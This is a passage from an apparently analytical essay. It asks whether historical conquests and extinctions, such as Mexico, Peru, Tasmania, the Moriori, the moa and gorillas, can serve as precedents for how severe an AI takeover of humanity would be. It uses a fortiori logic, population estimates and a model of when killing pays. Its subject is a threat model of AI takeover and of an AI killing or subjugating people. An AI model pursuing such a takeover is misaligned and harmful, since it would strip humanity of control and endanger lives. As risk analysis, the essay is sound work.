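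The phrase "all the more" probably encourages this mistake, since it suggests that the conclusion should contain more of something. Sion regards the phrase as rhetorical emphasis, because a valid conclusion is exactly as certain as the premise it came from. D'Almeida gives it a more useful meaning, which is that the conclusion is harder to defeat. Suppose the man refuses cider because alcohol gives him headaches, but he might make an exception to taste a wine his son has made. If stronger drinks give him worse headaches, fewer considerations could persuade him to drink whisky than cider, although he refuses both drinks equally. D'Almeida notes that the worse headaches are a further premise, since the headaches might be just as bad with any drink above the limit.

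A larger gap in power can strengthen an argument about AI in this way. Cortés nearly lost several times, and with worse luck he would have. If an AI had a much larger advantage, the bad luck and quarrels that could have saved the Aztecs would be less likely to save humanity. A takeover would be harder to prevent, and in that sense there is "more reason" to expect one. But the expected outcome is still the one in the premise, a takeover, rather than something more severe.

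### The premise that would allow more

A larger conclusion is valid if the argument has another premise:

- P is more R than Q is.
- Q is R enough to be S to a certain degree.
- S increases as R increases.
- Therefore, P is R enough to be S to a greater degree.

The third line is the proportionality premise, which Rabbi Tarfon needed for his first argument about the ox. Sion treats such an a crescendo argument as two arguments. The a fortiori part shows that P reaches at least the same degree of S as Q, and the proportionality premise then raises the result. He criticises both those who think every a fortiori argument allows a proportional conclusion and those who think none does.

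In Sion's example, product A is more expensive than product B, and a certain quantity of B costs $1000. By a fortiori argument, the same quantity of A costs at least $1000. A price list may show that it costs $1250, but that figure comes from the list, and a buyer who has the list doesn't need the argument.

The same would be true of conquests. If historians had established how severity depends on advantage, a forecaster could estimate the AI's advantage and calculate the severity from it, without comparing the AI to Cortés. Without such a relation, we can't infer from an AI being a thousand times further ahead that the outcome would be a thousand times worse, or worse by any other specific amount. If we knew only that severity increases with advantage, we could conclude that the outcome for humanity would be worse than the one in Mexico, but it might be only slightly worse.

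Sion warns that stating a proportionality premise does not make it true. He notes that the real relation may rise in steps, go up and down, or have exceptions, as with bus fares that are $1 for children under 16 and $2 for adults, but $1 again for pensioners and the unemployed. Someone who had seen only the first two fares would expect a 70-year-old to pay at least as much as a 30-year-old.

### Lower bounds, ceilings and the shape of the curve

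Suppose that, other things being equal, severity never falls as the advantage grows. This assumption is weaker than proportionality, but it still gives a lower bound on severity. If the advantage in a precedent was smaller than the AI's, the outcome for humanity would be at least as severe as the outcome in that precedent.

An a fortiori argument from the conquest of Mexico to AI gives a lower bound on severity, but no ceiling. A stronger party's failure implies that a weaker one would fail too, but the reverse doesn't follow. If Jack cannot run a mile in 5 minutes, neither can Jill, who is slower, but Jill's failure doesn't show that Jack would fail. So a ceiling for AI would have to come from a precedent in which the stronger side's advantage was at least as large as the AI's would be. If the weaker side survived even then, humanity should survive too, provided that severity never falls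 as advantage grows. The survival of people in Mexico can't supply that ceiling, because the conquerors' advantage was much smaller. Emphasising how far a superintelligence would be ahead of Cortés makes the lower bound more secure, but also makes Mexico less suitable as a ceiling.

The assumption that severity never falls as the advantage grows is modest, but it is still a claim about the world, and in some cases a larger advantage went with less killing. The argument needs this assumption to show that an AI would kill at least as large a share of humanity as the Spanish conquest killed of the people of Mexico, but not to show that a takeover would bring at least subjugation, which follows from the definition of a takeover.

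An invented example shows how little one precedent reveals about what lies above the lower bound. Measure severity by the share of the weaker side that dies, and measure advantage in made-up units. In the only known conquest, the invader had an advantage of 2, and 20% of the losers died. An AI would have an advantage of 8. Here are three possible relations between the two:

- **Straight line:** the share that dies is 10% times the advantage, up to 100%.
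- **Levelling off:** the share is 30% × advantage ÷ (advantage + 1), so it rises more and more slowly and never reaches 30%.
- **Threshold:** the share is 20% for any advantage below 5 and 100% from 5 upwards.

| Relation | Deaths at an advantage of 2 | At 4 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Levelling off | 20% | 24% | 27% |
| Threshold | 20% | 20% | 100% |

All three fit the precedent exactly, and severity never falls in any of them. Yet for an AI, the straight line gives mass death on a scale far beyond the precedent, the levelling-off curve gives something only a little worse than the precedent, and the threshold gives extinction. The lower bound of 20% is correct under all three, but the precedent gives no reason to prefer one to another.

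More precedents would help only partly. Suppose historians found a second conquest with an advantage of 4, in which about 22% of the losers died. That would be strong evidence against the straight line, but it would not distinguish between the other two, because 20%, 22% and 24% are all within the error of any historical death toll. The threshold could also be at 10 instead of 5, which would lower the expected share of deaths at an advantage of 8 from 100% to 20% without changing anything at 2 or 4. If a threshold lies above all the known cases, counting the dead in those cases will not reveal it. A forecaster would have to know why conquerors kill or spare people, and whether those reasons would change with a much larger advantage.

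The example also makes history look more orderly than it is. No one has a unit for measuring advantage, and two conquests with equal advantages could end very differently because the conquerors wanted different things. A realistic version would have a wide range of outcomes at each level of advantage, so a single case would not determine even one point on the curve.

### Three ways to read dayo

The reply "it is enough" to an argument about AI could limit what that argument proves, what to believe until other arguments come in, or the outcome itself.

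Dayo is correct as a limit on what the argument proves, and the four-term proof shows why. The Mexico case and a larger advantage don't prove anything more severe than the outcome in Mexico. But this follows from the ordinary limits of deductive argument, so it doesn't need a special rule. The argument can support a more severe conclusion once someone adds a well-supported proportionality premise.

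Dayo is harder to defend as a limit on what to believe. Suppose a buyer knows only that B costs $1000 and A costs more. If he sets aside exactly $1000 for A until he sees the price list, he is certain to have too little. A sensible buyer would consider a range of prices above $1000. Severity is slightly different from price, because a larger advantage might not increase it. But expecting exactly the precedent's severity assumes that severity doesn't rise with advantage, and that assumption needs as much support as the assumption that it rises steeply.

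A forecaster lacks a court's reason to favour the lower figure, because underestimating a danger can do as much harm as overestimating it. This reading is sensible only as a rule for debate. Someone who cites the conquest of Mexico to predict extinction needs a further argument, and so does someone who predicts that nothing worse than subjugation will happen.

Dayo can limit the outcome itself only if whoever applies the rule also decides the outcome. God decided how long Miriam would stay outside the camp, and a court decides what the owner of an ox pays. But no one would decide the result of a conflict between AI and humanity by looking up a precedent. Reading dayo as a limit on outcomes also leads to contradictions. A forecaster who began with Afonso's capture of ports would get a ceiling close to displacement, while one who began with Pizarro would get a ceiling of subjugation. What an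 AI does can't depend on which conquest a forecaster read about first. If dayo instead limits what an argument can prove, the two ceilings don't conflict, because different premises support different conclusions.

Scholars have disagreed over whether the rabbis meant dayo as a rule of logic. Hyam Maccoby, who wrote a book on the philosophy of the Talmud, identified it with the principle that a deductive conclusion cannot contain information missing from the premises. Sion quotes Ventura, who translated Maimonides' book on logic, making the same point. Sion held a similar view when he published *Judaic Logic* in 1995, but he later came to see dayo as a moral rule.

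His main reason is the Sages' second reply to Rabbi Tarfon, which a ban on conclusions that go beyond their premises can't explain. His figures for the Mishnah also give the change some support. Sion counts 46 a fortiori arguments there and classes ten of them as proportional, but the Sages' objection to Rabbi Tarfon is the only place there where anyone invokes dayo. If dayo were a law of logic, one would expect someone to raise it against the other proportional arguments too. Maccoby could reply that those arguments relied on a good unstated premise of proportionality. But then Rabbi Tarfon could use the same defence, and the Sages would need a reason other than logic to reject it.

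Allen Wiseman criticises Maccoby on different grounds. In his thesis, *A Contemporary Examination of the A Fortiori Argument Involving Jewish Traditions*, he accepts that the Mishnah usually keeps to the same or the least burdensome result. But he calls it extreme to claim that only the unchanged amount is ever correct, and he argues that this claim causes problems even within Jewish law. He thinks the amount in the conclusion comes, particularly in practical matters, from an extra decision procedure based on the relevant factors of the case. This agrees with d'Almeida's remark about the widow's "separate argument", although Wiseman is more willing to count sensible proportions as part of good a fortiori reasoning.

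The most important question for forecasts is whether dayo applies to conclusions about facts, and Sion thinks it does not. The rabbis could set aside the principle that a punishment should match the offence, because the people who make and enforce the law decide whether to apply it, but no one can set aside a proportion that exists in nature. If a heavier truck does more damage to a wall than a lighter one at the same speed, a judge can limit what the driver pays but cannot reduce the damage. Sion also believes that the rabbis ignored dayo in non-legal arguments, though he calls this an educated guess that would need checking against the whole Talmud.

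His point about nature doesn't depend on how that search turns out. If someone showed that severity increases with advantage, dayo would be no reason to reject a worse forecast for AI. The reason to reject one now is that the argument from Mexico doesn't establish that relationship.

### More likely or more deadly

An a fortiori argument can raise the risk of extinction without showing that a takeover would be any deadlier. The chance of extinction through an AI takeover is the product of two factors:

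chance of extinction = chance of takeover × chance of extinction if there is a takeover

Suppose someone puts the chance of takeover at 20% and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25% (both figures are invented). The chance of extinction is then 5%. She reads about Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, concludes that small forces win more often than she thought, and raises the chance of takeover to 40%. If the 25% stays the same, the chance of extinction doubles to 10%, although she has learned nothing about what an AI would do after winning.

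She already thought that one takeover in four would end in extinction, and the conquest persuaded her that takeovers are more likely. She did not infer extinction from the conquest, so it is no answer to her that the Spaniards did not exterminate the Aztecs. Her reasoning also respects dayo as a limit on proof, because she took from the precedent only what it showed, that the weaker side can lose.

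But the conquests do not support the 25%. Another reader might accept the same increase from 20% to 40% but think that an AI would exterminate humanity after only 2% of takeovers. His estimate of the risk rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. For a reader who thinks extermination would follow 90% of takeovers, it rises from 18% to 36%. All three readers have doubled their estimates for the same reason, yet those estimates still differ by as much as a factor of 45. If the argument from conquest shows only who wins, it gives no reason to prefer one of these estimates to another.

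The doubling also assumes that the chance of extinction after a takeover stays the same. A much larger advantage might make a takeover more likely but killing less useful to the AI. If the chance of extinction after a takeover fell from 25% to 12.5%, the overall risk would still be 5%, even though a takeover was twice as likely. If a larger advantage instead removed the AI's reasons for keeping people alive, and that chance rose to 50%, the overall risk would be 20%. Deciding between these figures requires evidence about how the stronger side treated people it had already defeated.

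## How severe were the outcomes in the precedents?

The Spaniards clearly did not exterminate the people of Mexico, but the Indigenous population of central Mexico fell by something like 80% to 96% in the century after the conquest. In 2023, 39.2 million people in Mexico identified as Indigenous and 7.4 million spoke an Indigenous language, according to *Estadísticas a propósito del Día Internacional de los Pueblos Indígenas* (2025), a release from Mexico's national statistics institute, INEGI. The 39.2 million figure measures how people see themselves rather than descent, and many of those counted also have European ancestors.

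### Counting the losses in Mexico and Peru

No one took a census of Mexico in 1519. The best-known estimate, 25.2 million for central Mexico, comes from Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah of the University of California, Berkeley. They relied mainly on tribute records, which listed the maize, cloth and other goods that each town owed. They converted the goods into money, estimated how much each taxpayer paid, and used these figures to estimate the population.

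Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró (2023), in *Epidemias, población y tributo en Nueva España en el siglo XVI*, consider it unsafe to estimate population from tribute for the early years. Even in 1569, the year with the most price data, maize cost about four times as much in some towns as in others. The tribute per head that Cook and Borah calculated from a survey of the late 1540s ranged from 2 reales in one town to 63 in another, so a town's tribute is a poor guide to its population. Carrying these uncertainties through the calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 28 million people for 1519. The figure for 1568, about 2.65 million, is much more reliable because officials had begun to count taxpayers, and even Cook and Borah's critics accept it.

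Other estimates for 1519 fall inside that range. Lovell (2020), surveying the debate in *Columbus and COVID-19*, reports estimates of 5 to 10 million by Rudolph Zambardino, a critic of Cook and Borah's arithmetic, and 4.5 million by Ángel Rosenblat. Some scholars on Rosenblat's side of the debate thought the population never fell by more than a third, but Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, writes that most researchers now find such low estimates untenable. She describes a fall to about 1 million from a disputed starting population of 10 to 25 million.

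Scholars also disagree about the course of the decline. Cook and Borah's figures fall at every count, from 25.2 million in 1518 to 6.3 million in 1548 and 1.1 million in 1605. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró prefer the approach of George Kubler, an architectural historian who compared lists of the same towns at three dates. He found that the population dropped sharply during the great epidemics, partly recovered between them, and had fallen by about 60% in total by 1595.

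Noble David Cook, who wrote the standard work on Peru, took a different approach from the Berkeley method and compared the results of six methods. He settled on 9 million people before the conquest, within a range of 4 to 15 million, and about 600,000 a century later. One of his methods started from the population in 1620 and added back the likely deaths in each known epidemic, assuming for example that the first smallpox outbreak killed 30% to 50% of the population. That method gave at most 3.2 million people before the conquest.

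| Region and estimate | Before the conquest | Low point | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico, Cook and Borah | 25.2 million | 1.1 million (1605) | 96% |
| Central Mexico, Newson's range | 10–25 million | About 1 million | 90–96% |
| Central Mexico, Zambardino's range with the same low point | 5–10 million | About 1 million | 80–90% |
| Peru, Noble David Cook's preferred figure | 9 million | 600,000 (1620) | 93% |
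| Peru, his full range | 4–15 million | 600,000 (1620) | 85–96% |
| Peru, his epidemic model | 3.2 million | 670,000 (1620) | 79% |

Estimates of the starting population differ by a factor of five, but the percentage declines they imply are much closer together. If the low point is about right, even a conservative starting figure implies that the population fell by roughly four fifths.

Early deaths explain only part of the fall in recorded population. Birth rates fell too, and Newson points out that a population shrinking by only 1% a year halves in 70 years. Some people moved away from the towns where officials counted them, or had children whom the officials no longer classed as Indigenous. The losses also varied widely by region. In the highlands of the central Andes, about one person remained in 1571 for every 3.4 before the conquest, but on the nearby coast it was one for every 58.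 Mexico's Indigenous population began to recover in the 1620s and 1630s, while Peru's kept falling until the second half of the eighteenth century.

### How much of the loss was due to disease?

Newson considers deaths in battle relatively minor beside the epidemics. Both empires fell quickly, which limited the fighting, although in Peru many Indigenous people also died as auxiliaries in wars between rival Spaniards. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the first smallpox epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico. It attributes another 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, which Nahuatl speakers called cocoliztli, or "pest". Bernardino de Sahagún, a friar who lived through both, wrote that he buried more than 10,000 people in one part of Mexico City during the 1545 epidemic.

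These figures add up to 12 to 25 million deaths. If the population fell by 24 million, as Cook and Borah estimated, disease would account for between half and all of the loss. But the comparison is crude, because births between epidemics replaced some of the dead, and it assumes a very large starting population. If Zambardino was right, central Mexico had fewer than 12 million people to begin with. No one has a reliable figure for the share of deaths due to disease.

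Historians dispute how severe the first epidemic was. Francis Brooks described the smallpox of 1520 as a mild attack, and McCaa (1994) responded by re-examining the Spanish and Nahuatl accounts in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró distrust almost every early total, but still conclude that there was a catastrophe and that epidemics were central to it.

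It is also unclear whether the Spaniards brought the deadliest diseases. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think cocoliztli may have been a local haemorrhagic fever spread by rodents and made worse by extreme drought. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* treats the cause as still unknown. If the fever was local, some of its victims might have died even without the conquest, though hunger and forced labour could have made them less likely to survive.

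The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci argues that disease alone cannot explain the decline, because peoples exposed to the same diseases fared very differently. In *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006), he notes that the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics, and that civil wars were the main cause of decline in Peru during the first two decades of Spanish rule. He also blames forced labour, the disruption of society and obstacles to having children. Lovell gives disease more weight, as the most plausible explanation for the scale of the losses, but also includes war and exploitation among the causes. The two views are compatible if disease explains most of the deaths and Spanish rule explains much of the variation between regions.

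The causes of death affect how much of the death toll is relevant to an argument about AI. Deaths from smallpox, like victories won through it, give no reason to expect worse outcomes from a more skilful invader, unless that invader spread a disease deliberately. Deaths from overwork, hunger and social collapse are more relevant, because a conqueror can cause them without disease. Livi-Bacci's comparisons suggest that many people died in these ways, but don't show how many.

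### What Spanish rule was like

The Spanish Crown granted individual colonists encomiendas, exclusive rights to tribute and labour from particular Indigenous communities. Newson explains that people in Mexico and Peru had already paid tribute and provided labour under their own rulers, so the Spaniards could adapt the existing system and control the workforce through alliances with native leaders. In the 1530s and 1540s, many Mexican towns still delivered tribute at intervals taken from the old calendar, such as every 20 or 80 days.

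In *Encomenderos españoles y British Residents*, García Martínez (2011) compares the holders of encomiendas with the British agents who later supervised Indian princes, and argues that early colonial Mexico was a case of indirect rule. The native lords eventually lost this position. Menegus Bornemann (1999) writes in *El gobierno de los indios en la Nueva España, siglo XVI* that defenders of the lords' right to govern had Charles V's support, but lost influence after Philip II came to the throne.

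Towns could sometimes resist Spanish demands through the courts. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró describe how officials raised the tribute of the town of Acatlán from 500 pesos in 1558 to 1,216 pesos plus maize in 1564. Many residents left, the town appealed, and by 1566 its tribute had fallen to 1,048 pesos and a smaller amount of maize. The Crown had also banned the enslavement of Indigenous people in 1542, though colonists often ignored the law. The people of Acatlán were subjugated in the ordinary sense. They had no say in who ruled them, but their rulers expected them to go on living, working and paying.

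INEI's *La Autoidentificación Étnica* reports that 5.8 million people in Peru's 2017 census identified with an Indigenous people of the Andes, including 5.2 million who identified as Quechua. The 5.8 million were about a quarter of the population aged 12 or over, the group the figures cover. Lovell estimates that Guatemala's Indigenous population fell by 93% in the century after 1520, yet Maya peoples now make up roughly half the country's population. A population can lose more than nine tenths of its members and still recover, given several centuries and rulers who do not try to exterminate it.

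### Ports in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque's victories had a much milder outcome for most people in the region. Borah's *Renaissance Europe and the Population of America* describes European expansion in most of Asia and Africa as exploring coasts and setting up trading posts, with little conquest inland. Afonso captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and secured Hormuz in 1515. Portuguese captains used these ports to tax and police shipping, and made merchants buy passes to sail. The large inland states kept their own rulers, and their populations did not collapse.

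People inside the captured ports fared worse. When Afonso retook Goa, his men massacred its Muslim inhabitants, and he reported thousands of deaths to his king. The Portuguese also later ruled much of coastal Sri Lanka. It is therefore fair to say that the Portuguese controlled ports rather than peoples in the region as a whole, but this was not true of Goa.

The same kingdom had a very different effect in Brazil, which its ships reached in 1500. Newson cites an estimate that Amazonian societies shrank by a ratio of 35 to 1, or 97%, though the size of the original population is highly uncertain. Portuguese ships and guns were much the same on both oceans. Differences in disease, the strength of local states and what the Portuguese wanted evidently mattered a great deal, so we cannot predict how the weaker side will fare from the invader's technology alone.

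### Peoples said to have been exterminated

The first inhabitants of the Canary Islands, the Taíno of the Caribbean, the Aboriginal Tasmanians and the Moriori of the Chatham Islands all have living descendants, although histories often describe these peoples as extinct. In each case, invaders destroyed an independent society, and most of its members died or disappeared from the records.

Europeans conquered the **Canary Islands** one by one between 1402 and 1496. The inhabitants, often called Guanches, had come from North Africa more than a thousand years earlier and probably numbered in the tens of thousands. War, enslavement, deportation and disease destroyed their communities, and their languages died out within about two centuries. But many survivors, especially women, had children with the settlers. Comparisons of ancient and modern DNA suggest that people on Gran Canaria today get between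 16% and 31% of their ancestry from the original islanders.

**The Taíno.** Estimates of the 1492 population of Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, range from 60,000 to 8 million. Lovell reports that some scholars think it is futile to estimate the number. There is much less doubt about the outcome. By 1519 only a small remnant of the population was left, and Newson describes many Caribbean groups as virtually extinct by the middle of the 16th century.

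The cause is harder to establish. Lovell attributes the collapse mainly to smallpox and cites evidence that it arrived as early as 1493, on Columbus's second voyage. Livi-Bacci dates the first smallpox epidemics in the islands to 1518, when the Taíno were already close to extinction. If he is right, forced labour and the breakup of communities caused most of the collapse, and the Taíno are a better precedent for what conquerors can do without an epidemic. The question remains open because other diseases could have arrived before 1518.

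Even here, "extinct" describes the society better than the people. Many Puerto Ricans, Dominicans and Cubans have Taíno ancestors. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, and a large share of Puerto Ricans inherited theirs from Indigenous women. Some people in the Caribbean and the United States identify as Taíno today, though Taíno society did not continue without a break from 1492.

Tasmania probably had 3,000 to 8,000 Aboriginal inhabitants when the British settled it in 1803. By the mid-1830s, after a decade of violent conflict, the colonial government had moved most of the roughly 200 known survivors to Flinders Island, where many more died. In 1847 it moved the remaining 47 back to the Tasmanian mainland. When a woman named Truganini died in 1876, newspapers reported the death of the last Tasmanian.

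They were wrong. European seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait had been living with Aboriginal women since the early nineteenth century, often after abducting them, and the women's descendants form much of today's Aboriginal community. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island and recorded Aboriginal songs around 1900, also has many descendants. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census, although some of them have roots elsewhere in Australia.

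Historians still argue over how many Tasmanians the settlers killed. Keith Windschuttle accepted only about 120 killings as plausible, while most specialists put the number at 600 or more and add that many deaths went unrecorded. Disease, abduction and very low birth rates account for much of the rest of the population decline. Historians also dispute whether the British government intended to destroy the Tasmanians, but its intent does not change what happened to their society.

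**The Moriori** lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, and had a long-standing law against killing. In 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with guns on a European ship. They killed some of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders later listed the 1,663 people who had been alive when the invaders came. By 1862, only 101 of them were left. According to the elders, the invaders had killed 226, and the other 1,336 had died of "despair", which presumably also covers disease and the effects of slavery. Tommy Solomon, whom newspapers called the last full-blooded Moriori, died in 1933. Nearly 1,000 people identified as Moriori in New Zealand's 2018 census, and the government reached a settlement with them in the early 2020s.

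The mistaken reports of extinction in Tasmania and the Chathams came from counting only people without ancestors from other groups. By that standard, a people with thousands of descendants can count as extinct. It seems wrong to exclude people who descend from the Moriori and consider themselves Moriori. The invaders caused mass death and ended an independent society, but they did not cause extinction.

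Many of these peoples survived because some of them had children with the invaders. Humans could not survive an AI takeover that way. The cases do show that conquerors often leave some people alive, but the survival of mixed families is weak evidence that an AI would spare some humans.

### When humans were the stronger species

Other species provide the clearest cases of extinction and the most famous comparison in the debate about AI, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are much more intelligent than humans. His question is about control, and gorillas would be in a bad position even if humans never killed any.

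Both gorilla species survive, but conservationists class them as critically endangered. There are more than 300,000 western gorillas, though their number is falling, and far fewer eastern gorillas. The main human causes are hunting, logging, mining and farming, but Ebola has also killed thousands of western gorillas. Mountain gorillas, which belong to the eastern species, have increased since the 1980s to just over 1,000 because people decided to protect them. The scale was made for peoples and fits gorillas badly, because although many have died and they have lost much of their land, no one rules them in the way that the Spanish ruled Mexico.

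The history of horses is different, because humans already controlled them when the relationship changed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. After cars, trucks and tractors took over their work, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960. Owners sent many to slaughter, but most of the decline came from breeding fewer replacements. Horse numbers have since risen, mainly because people enjoy riding them. No one disputes that humans caused the decline. So a useful population can shrink by almost nine tenths without any war when its work loses its value. But horses owned nothing and could not object, and humans controlled their breeding.

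The extinctions of large mammals over roughly the last 50,000 years were more severe. Australia lost nearly 90% of its genera of large mammals, South America about 80% and North America about 70%. Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, lost only about 20%. On several continents the extinctions followed the arrival of humans, which suggests that hunting was a major cause. Some researchers give more weight to climate change, particularly in North America, where humans spread at about the same time as the climate shifted abruptly. The Australian extinctions are much older and difficult to date. Many researchers now consider humans the main cause overall, but the relative importance of humans and climate probably varied by region and species.

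Island cases are less doubtful. When people settled New Zealand around 1300, it had nine species of moa, which were large flightless birds. All nine were extinct within about two centuries. Sailors reached the last population of Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters had killed it off by 1768. In both cases, hunters killed animals for food faster than the animals could reproduce, which was enough to cause extinction whether or not the hunters wanted it.

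Neanderthals are the extinct group most like modern humans. They made tools and used fire, and it is unclear whether they were less intelligent than modern humans. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years but disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for food and land or sometimes killed them, and climate change may have contributed. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups, and simulations suggest that inbreeding and bad luck could have been enough to wipe out such a population even without competition.

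Neanderthals also left descendants of a sort, since most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from them. But unlike the Moriori, they have no surviving community, and no one today has mostly Neanderthal ancestors, so it is reasonable to count them as extinct. Their disappearance shows that one human population can die out after another arrives, but not that this usually happens or that a difference in intelligence was the cause.

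### The choice of source case

The cases below run roughly from the mildest outcome to the most severe.

| Case | Outcome for the weaker side | Who is left | Role of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| States around the Indian Ocean | Displacement from ports and trade; massacre and subjugation in some ports | Large populations that mostly kept their own rulers | Clear |
| Gorillas | Loss of land and heavy losses of life | More than 300,000, in two endangered species | Large, alongside Ebola |
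| Horses in the United States | A fall of almost 90% in a population that humans already controlled | Several million | Clear |
| Mexico and Peru | Subjugation and mass death | Millions of Indigenous people | Clear for subjugation; disputed for the share of deaths |
| Canary Islands, Taíno, Tasmania, Moriori | Mass death and the end of an independent society | Descendants, most of them with mixed ancestry | Clear for the end of the society; disputed for some of the deaths |
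| Neanderthals | Extinction | About 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa | Uncertain |
| Large mammals of the last 50,000 years | Extinction of many species | None of those species | Probably large; varies by region |
| Moa and Steller's sea cow | Extinction | None | Clear |

The claim that the precedent shows only subjugation holds for only some of the precedents. Even for Mexico, it holds only if one looks at who governed and ignores how many died. Someone who wants a more severe conclusion can start from the moa instead, changing the source case as Rabbi Tarfon did. But the argument then depends on whether an AI's relation to humanity is enough like a hunter's relation to a moa.

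The moas' situation differed from that of humans facing AI in several ways. Moas could not negotiate, form alliances or understand what was happening to them. They also had no part in creating the hunters, whereas humans are building AI systems and can try to influence what those systems want. The hunters killed moas for meat, which an AI would not need. Anyone arguing from the moa would have to show that an AI would have a comparable reason to destroy humans, or would destroy them as a side effect of something else it wanted.

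The island peoples were human, but their situation was also unlike humanity's. Fewer than 1,700 Moriori lived on one small group of islands, with no allies and nowhere to retreat, whereas more than 8 billion humans are spread across every continent. The Moriori case also gives little support to the idea that a larger advantage brings a worse outcome. Their invaders had guns but were outnumbered, and had a far smaller technological lead than an advanced AI might have over humanity. Yet they destroyed a larger share of the population than many stronger conquerors did elsewhere.

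Harsher cases can be more similar to AI in some respects. If an AI became vastly more intelligent than any human, the gap might resemble the one in Russell's comparison, between humans and gorillas, more than the one between Spaniards and Aztecs, who were equally intelligent. But Russell's comparison lacks almost everything that made the conquest of Mexico seem relevant, including diplomacy, captured rulers and a population that the victors could tax. The Neanderthals were human and went extinct, but no one knows how far modern humans caused their extinction, so the case cannot establish what a stronger rival does.

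People who expect a milder outcome face the same difficulty. The states of the Indian Ocean escaped conquest partly because they were strong, populous and familiar with gunpowder, and humanity might have no equivalent protection against an AI. The survival of Indigenous people in Mexico under Spanish rule is relevant only if an AI would have a similar reason to keep its subjects alive. The choice of precedent has to rest on what caused the outcome and whether the same cause would be present in a conflict with AI, however mild or terrible the outcome was.

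## When do the strong destroy the weak rather than rule them?

A larger advantage leads to a worse outcome only if something connects the two. One possible connection is what the stronger side wants. The hunters of New Zealand wanted meat and wiped out the moa, while the Spaniards in Mexico wanted tribute and kept people alive to pay it. Historians and economists have both tried to use victors' aims to explain why some rule the people they defeat and others drive them out or kill them.

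### Labour or land

In the best-known explanation, the historian Patrick Wolfe argues that whether colonists destroy a people or rule them depends on whether the colonists want the people's labour or their land. Colonists who live off the work of the local population need that population alive, but for settlers who come to farm the land themselves, it is an obstacle.

*The Settler Complex* (Wolfe 2013) describes how the United States ruled one people while destroying another. Slaveholders treated enslaved Africans harshly but kept them alive as valuable property, and the enslaved population kept growing after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808. Native Americans were in the way of settlement, and settlers used whatever means they had to get rid of them. In the South, some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws lost their homes to make room for cotton, and slaveholders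 moved in hundreds of thousands of enslaved people to grow it. White Americans had the same guns and the same government in both cases, so the size of their advantage does little to explain the difference.

Settlers usually began by trying to make the local people work for them, but soon gave up. Wolfe's reasons include that workers who knew the country could escape to friends and relatives nearby, and that the settlers' diseases killed many of them. The difficulty was making people work in their own country. Settlers in Fiji considered Fijians useless as workers and brought in South Asians, while planters in Queensland shipped Fijians to Australia and worked them hard on sugar plantations. The founder of New Orleans proposed exchanging local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, because Native people could hardly run away from an island. Being useful therefore protects people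 only if the stronger side can control their work and cannot easily get it from others.

Wanting land also does not have to lead to killing. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe distinguishes genocide from the broader aim of eliminating a native society, which has sometimes led to genocide. Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families to raise them as white, which was a way to end a people without killing its members. The demand for land explains displacement and the destruction of societies well, but it explains extinction less well, because a settler who already has the land gains nothing more by killing its former owners.

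The distinction is also less clear than it looks. Wolfe himself lists exceptions, such as the Spanish mines in the Andes and the Australian cattle industry, both of which relied on local workers. Zwiers (2025), in *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?*, adds plantations on Java, where the Dutch officer Johannes van den Bosch bought an estate in the early nineteenth century. He described the land around it as an empty wilderness, as a frontier settler might, but he wanted labour as well as land and had local people farm it.

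The Taíno are a harder case for Wolfe. The Spaniards on Hispaniola wanted their labour, and the population collapsed anyway. A colonist who expects to go home rich in a few years may work people to death even if the colony would do better by keeping them alive. Disease also makes cause and effect hard to separate. If settlers imported workers partly because so many local people had died, the lack of demand for local labour was a result of the deaths as well as a cause. Wolfe's distinction is best treated as a tendency with many exceptions.

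### A model of when killing pays

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) presents a mathematical model of a related idea. One of two groups in a country controls the government, and the other decides whether to rebel. If it does, both sides spend resources on fighting, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The winners then divide the government's revenue and decide how many of the losers to kill or expel.

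The revenue comes from taxes on what people produce and from natural resources such as oil, which takes few workers to extract. The winners must leave the losers a minimum share of this revenue, equal to the losers' share of the population multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the losers get as much per head as everyone else, and if it is 0, they get nothing. The economists use λ to represent everything that stops the winners from taking more, including the danger of another rebellion, a commitment to democracy and pressure from abroad.

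Killing has two effects on the winners' income. With fewer losers left, the winners have to give away a smaller share, but there are also fewer people to tax. Let W and L be the sizes of the winning and losing groups, T the tax revenue per person, E the income from natural resources and M the number of people the winners kill. The winners' part of the revenue is then:

[T × (W + L − M) + E] × [1 − λ × (L − M) ÷ (W + L − M)]

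The first bracket is the total revenue, which falls as people die, and the second is the winners' share of it, which rises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 60 winners and 40 losers, taxes bring in 20 in total, natural resources bring in another 20, and λ is 0.6. The table compares killing no one with killing all 40 losers, then varies one condition at a time to show how the choice can shift.

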